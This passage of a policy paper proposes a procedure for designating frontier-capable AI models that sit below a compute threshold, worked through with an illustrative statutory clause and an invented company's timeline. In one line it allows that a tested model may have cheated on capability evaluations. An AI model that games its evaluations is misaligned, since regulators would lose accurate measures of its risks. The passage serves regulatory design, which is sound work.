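Besides the final scores, the agency should give the developer the model version tested, the settings and tools used, the number of attempts and the model's answers. Private tests are difficult to share, because a developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require their outside auditors to read sensitive material on site, without copying it or taking notes. The agency could impose the same terms on a developer's experts. The agency would already have the records, so arranging this should take only a day or two.

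Rerunning the tests would take perhaps two weeks, which can overlap with the time for a written reply. The developer would want a low score, so the agency shouldn't let it choose a weak prompt or supply an altered model. The agency could let the developer show that the wrong version was tested, that the test answers had leaked into the training data, or that the model had cheated.

The second result should be combined with the first rather than replace it, so that a developer doesn't escape designation through luck. Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, another ten attempts would produce no successes about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

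### Protecting trade secrets

The FRONTIER Act lets developers leave trade secrets out of a published report if they describe and justify the omission. They must keep the omitted information for five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. This protects developers without delaying publication.

The confidential copies have weaker protection. Section 5 of the bill exempts material from the largest developers' outside assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Section 4, which covers model reports and incident reports, has no such exemption. It directs the Under Secretary to restrict access to incident reports, and the general exemption for trade secrets would still apply, but a small designated developer would be less certain than OpenAI or Google that its filings would stay confidential. State attorneys general can also ask to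 receive incident reports, so more officials would hold the information. A designation clause should extend the section 5 exemption to everything a designated developer files in confidence.

The agency should also keep the notice confidential until it issues a final order, as FSOC does with firms under review. Otherwise the publicity may harm a developer even if it avoids designation.

### Reasons and costs

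The agency might need a week to write its reasons for a designation. It should name the designated model and the model it matches, give the test results, and answer the developer's main objections. If the agency has changed its methods since publishing them, it should acknowledge the change and explain it. A court could then check the decision without reconstructing it from test logs.

Congress should settle whether the agency must weigh costs before designating a model, since MetLife's case raised the same question about designating companies. A new law could say that the agency need not weigh costs when it decides whether a model qualifies, because Congress already weighed them when it set the duties. If a small company shows that the duties would be unusually expensive for it, the agency could reduce or postpone them and still designate the model. The developer could request this in its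 written reply, so the request need not lengthen the process.

### Interim duties, expiry and rescission

While the case is pending, the agency could require the developer to keep its test records and report incidents confidentially. The agency can easily end these duties if the designation fails. Reports should not be published until the final order, because publication cannot be undone.

The law also needs a deadline for the first model report. The FRONTIER Act requires that report on or before a model's release, but an agency will usually designate a model after it has been released. The bill gives a company that first qualifies as a large developer at least 90 days to publish its framework. Thirty days should be enough for a report based mostly on tests the developer has already run.

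A reporting designation could last a year, compared with 90 days for a final emergency order. To renew it, the agency would have to test the model again and make a new finding. This would take staff time but wouldn't delay any reports. Automatic expiry would also keep developers from remaining designated just because the agency lost interest in a case and never closed it.

Developers should be able to seek rescission sooner, for example if they find an error in the tests or withdraw a closed model from service. Under section 8, the Secretary must answer such a request within 14 days and can quickly reject a repeat request that offers nothing new. The same rules would work for reporting. A developer would keep filing reports while its request was pending.

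### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum penalty for a late report is $1 million a day, even for a company with a handful of employees. A designation law could cap the penalty for small developers at $10,000 a day, the amount the bill sets for a large developer that fails to register. It could also let them report results they already have, as the toxics inventory does for plants. Small developers should still report serious incidents quickly, because their size doesn't make an incident less dangerous.

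Foreign developers may have no constitutional protection. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and lower courts have denied due process rights to foreign groups with no property or presence in the United States. If Congress wanted a company such as Moonshot AI to see the evidence and reply, the statute would have to give it that right. This could also help the agency, since a developer can point out testing mistakes wherever it is based. An extra 10 days for translation would be reasonable.

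If a foreign developer doesn't reply, the agency can decide on the evidence it has and publish its own test results. American businesses that run the model could then send incident reports through a channel like the one the FRONTIER Act would open to the public. These businesses would know how the model behaved on their systems, though not how the developer trained it.

Open-weight developers can't monitor every copy of their models, so they should have to report only incidents they learn about. Some of the FRONTIER Act's incident categories also make little sense for them. For example, the bill treats unauthorized access to a model's weights as an incident, but anyone can already download open weights. The duties should stay with the company that trained the model, unless someone else changes it substantially. If a model comes from a loose group of volunteers with no responsible organization,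 the agency may have nobody to designate and should just publish its findings.

### An illustrative clause

The following example clause does not come from any existing bill. It is written as if Congress had added it to a law like the FRONTIER Act, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

1. **Grounds.** The Under Secretary may designate a foundation model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer on finding that it is more likely than not as capable as a listed reference model. The finding must rest on at least two published tests, one of them with private questions.
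2. **Reference models and tests.** The Under Secretary shall list reference models that developers trained above the threshold and released within the past 18 months. The Under Secretary may use a test only after publishing its method, passing standard and margin of error for 60 days.
3. **Notice.** The Under Secretary shall confidentially send the developer the results, settings and model outputs behind the proposed finding. The developer has 30 days to reply in writing. Within the first 10 days, it may request a rerun and a short oral session, which the agency shall complete before the reply is due.
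4. **Decision.** Within 15 days of the reply deadline, the Under Secretary shall issue a final order with written reasons or drop the case.
5. **Duties.** From the date of the notice, the developer shall keep its test records and confidentially report any event it learns of that would be a critical safety incident if the model were a frontier model. Within 30 days of a final order, it shall publish a report with its test results and safeguards. It may omit trade secrets and add its disagreement. Designation brings no other duties under this Act.
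6. **Costs.** The Under Secretary need not consider costs in making the finding, but shall reduce or postpone a publication duty that the developer shows to be out of proportion to its size.
7. **Later versions.** The order covers any model the same developer makes by further training the designated one. The report on a later version is due on or before its release.
8. **End.** The order expires after 12 months unless the Under Secretary makes a new finding under this clause. The developer may request rescission at any time, and the Under Secretary shall decide within 14 days. Withdrawing a model from service is not a ground for rescission if the public can still obtain copies.
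9. **Review.** The developer may challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington within 30 days. The court shall apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. A lawsuit does not suspend the order unless the court says so.

### The clause applied to an invented model

Suppose an invented American company, Larkfield AI, trains a model called Heron-2 with 125 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

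6 × (125 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^25 operations

The training compute for Larkfield's model is 30% of the US threshold but three times the European one. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips would cost about $21 million. Larkfield has annual revenue of $20 million and publishes the model's weights. The agency published its five tests and its list of reference models on 3 January 2028.

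| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Larkfield releases Heron-2. |
| 8 March | Outside researchers report that it wrote a working cyberattack. The agency downloads the weights and begins testing. |
| 29 March | Heron-2 matches a reference model from October 2027 on three of the five tests, one of them private. |
| 3 April | The agency sends Larkfield a confidential notice. The duty to report incidents begins. |
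| 13 April | Larkfield requests a rerun, arguing that the answers to one public test had leaked into its training data. |
| 27 April | The rerun supports Larkfield on that test. The other two matches remain. |
| 3 May | Larkfield's written reply is due. It asks for extra time to publish because it has only one safety employee. |
| 16 May | The Under Secretary designates Heron-2 on the two remaining tests. The order explains why the third no longer counts and refuses the extra time, because Larkfield already has most of the results. |
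| 15 June | The public report is due. This is also the last day to sue. |
| 22 August | Larkfield releases Heron-2.1, made by further training Heron-2, and publishes a report on it the same day. |
| 2 October | Larkfield removes both models from its website and requests rescission. |
| 16 October | The Under Secretary refuses, because other websites still offer copies. |
| April 2029 | New tests show that neither model matches any model on the current reference list. |
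| 16 May 2029 | The designation expires. |

The final order comes 76 days after release. Testing and preparing the notice take the first 33 days, and Larkfield's reply period and the final decision take the other 43. If the agency allowed only 10 working days for the reply, as the EU does, the order would come about 16 days sooner, but the reply would be due around 17 April, ten days before the rerun was finished. The longer reply period also adds little safety risk, because Larkfield has had to report incidents since 3 April.

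The leaked test shows why the procedure is useful even when the developer loses. Without the rerun, the agency would have relied on a bad result, and Larkfield could have used that result to challenge the whole order in court. If the private test had been the one that failed, the agency would have had to drop the case.

If Larkfield had sued on 15 June, it would still have had to publish its report that day unless a judge suspended the order. If it had kept Heron-2's weights private, the agency would have had to test the model through ordinary paid access, and the notice might have come weeks later. The 30-day reply period would have been the same, but Larkfield could have ended the designation in October by shutting the model down.
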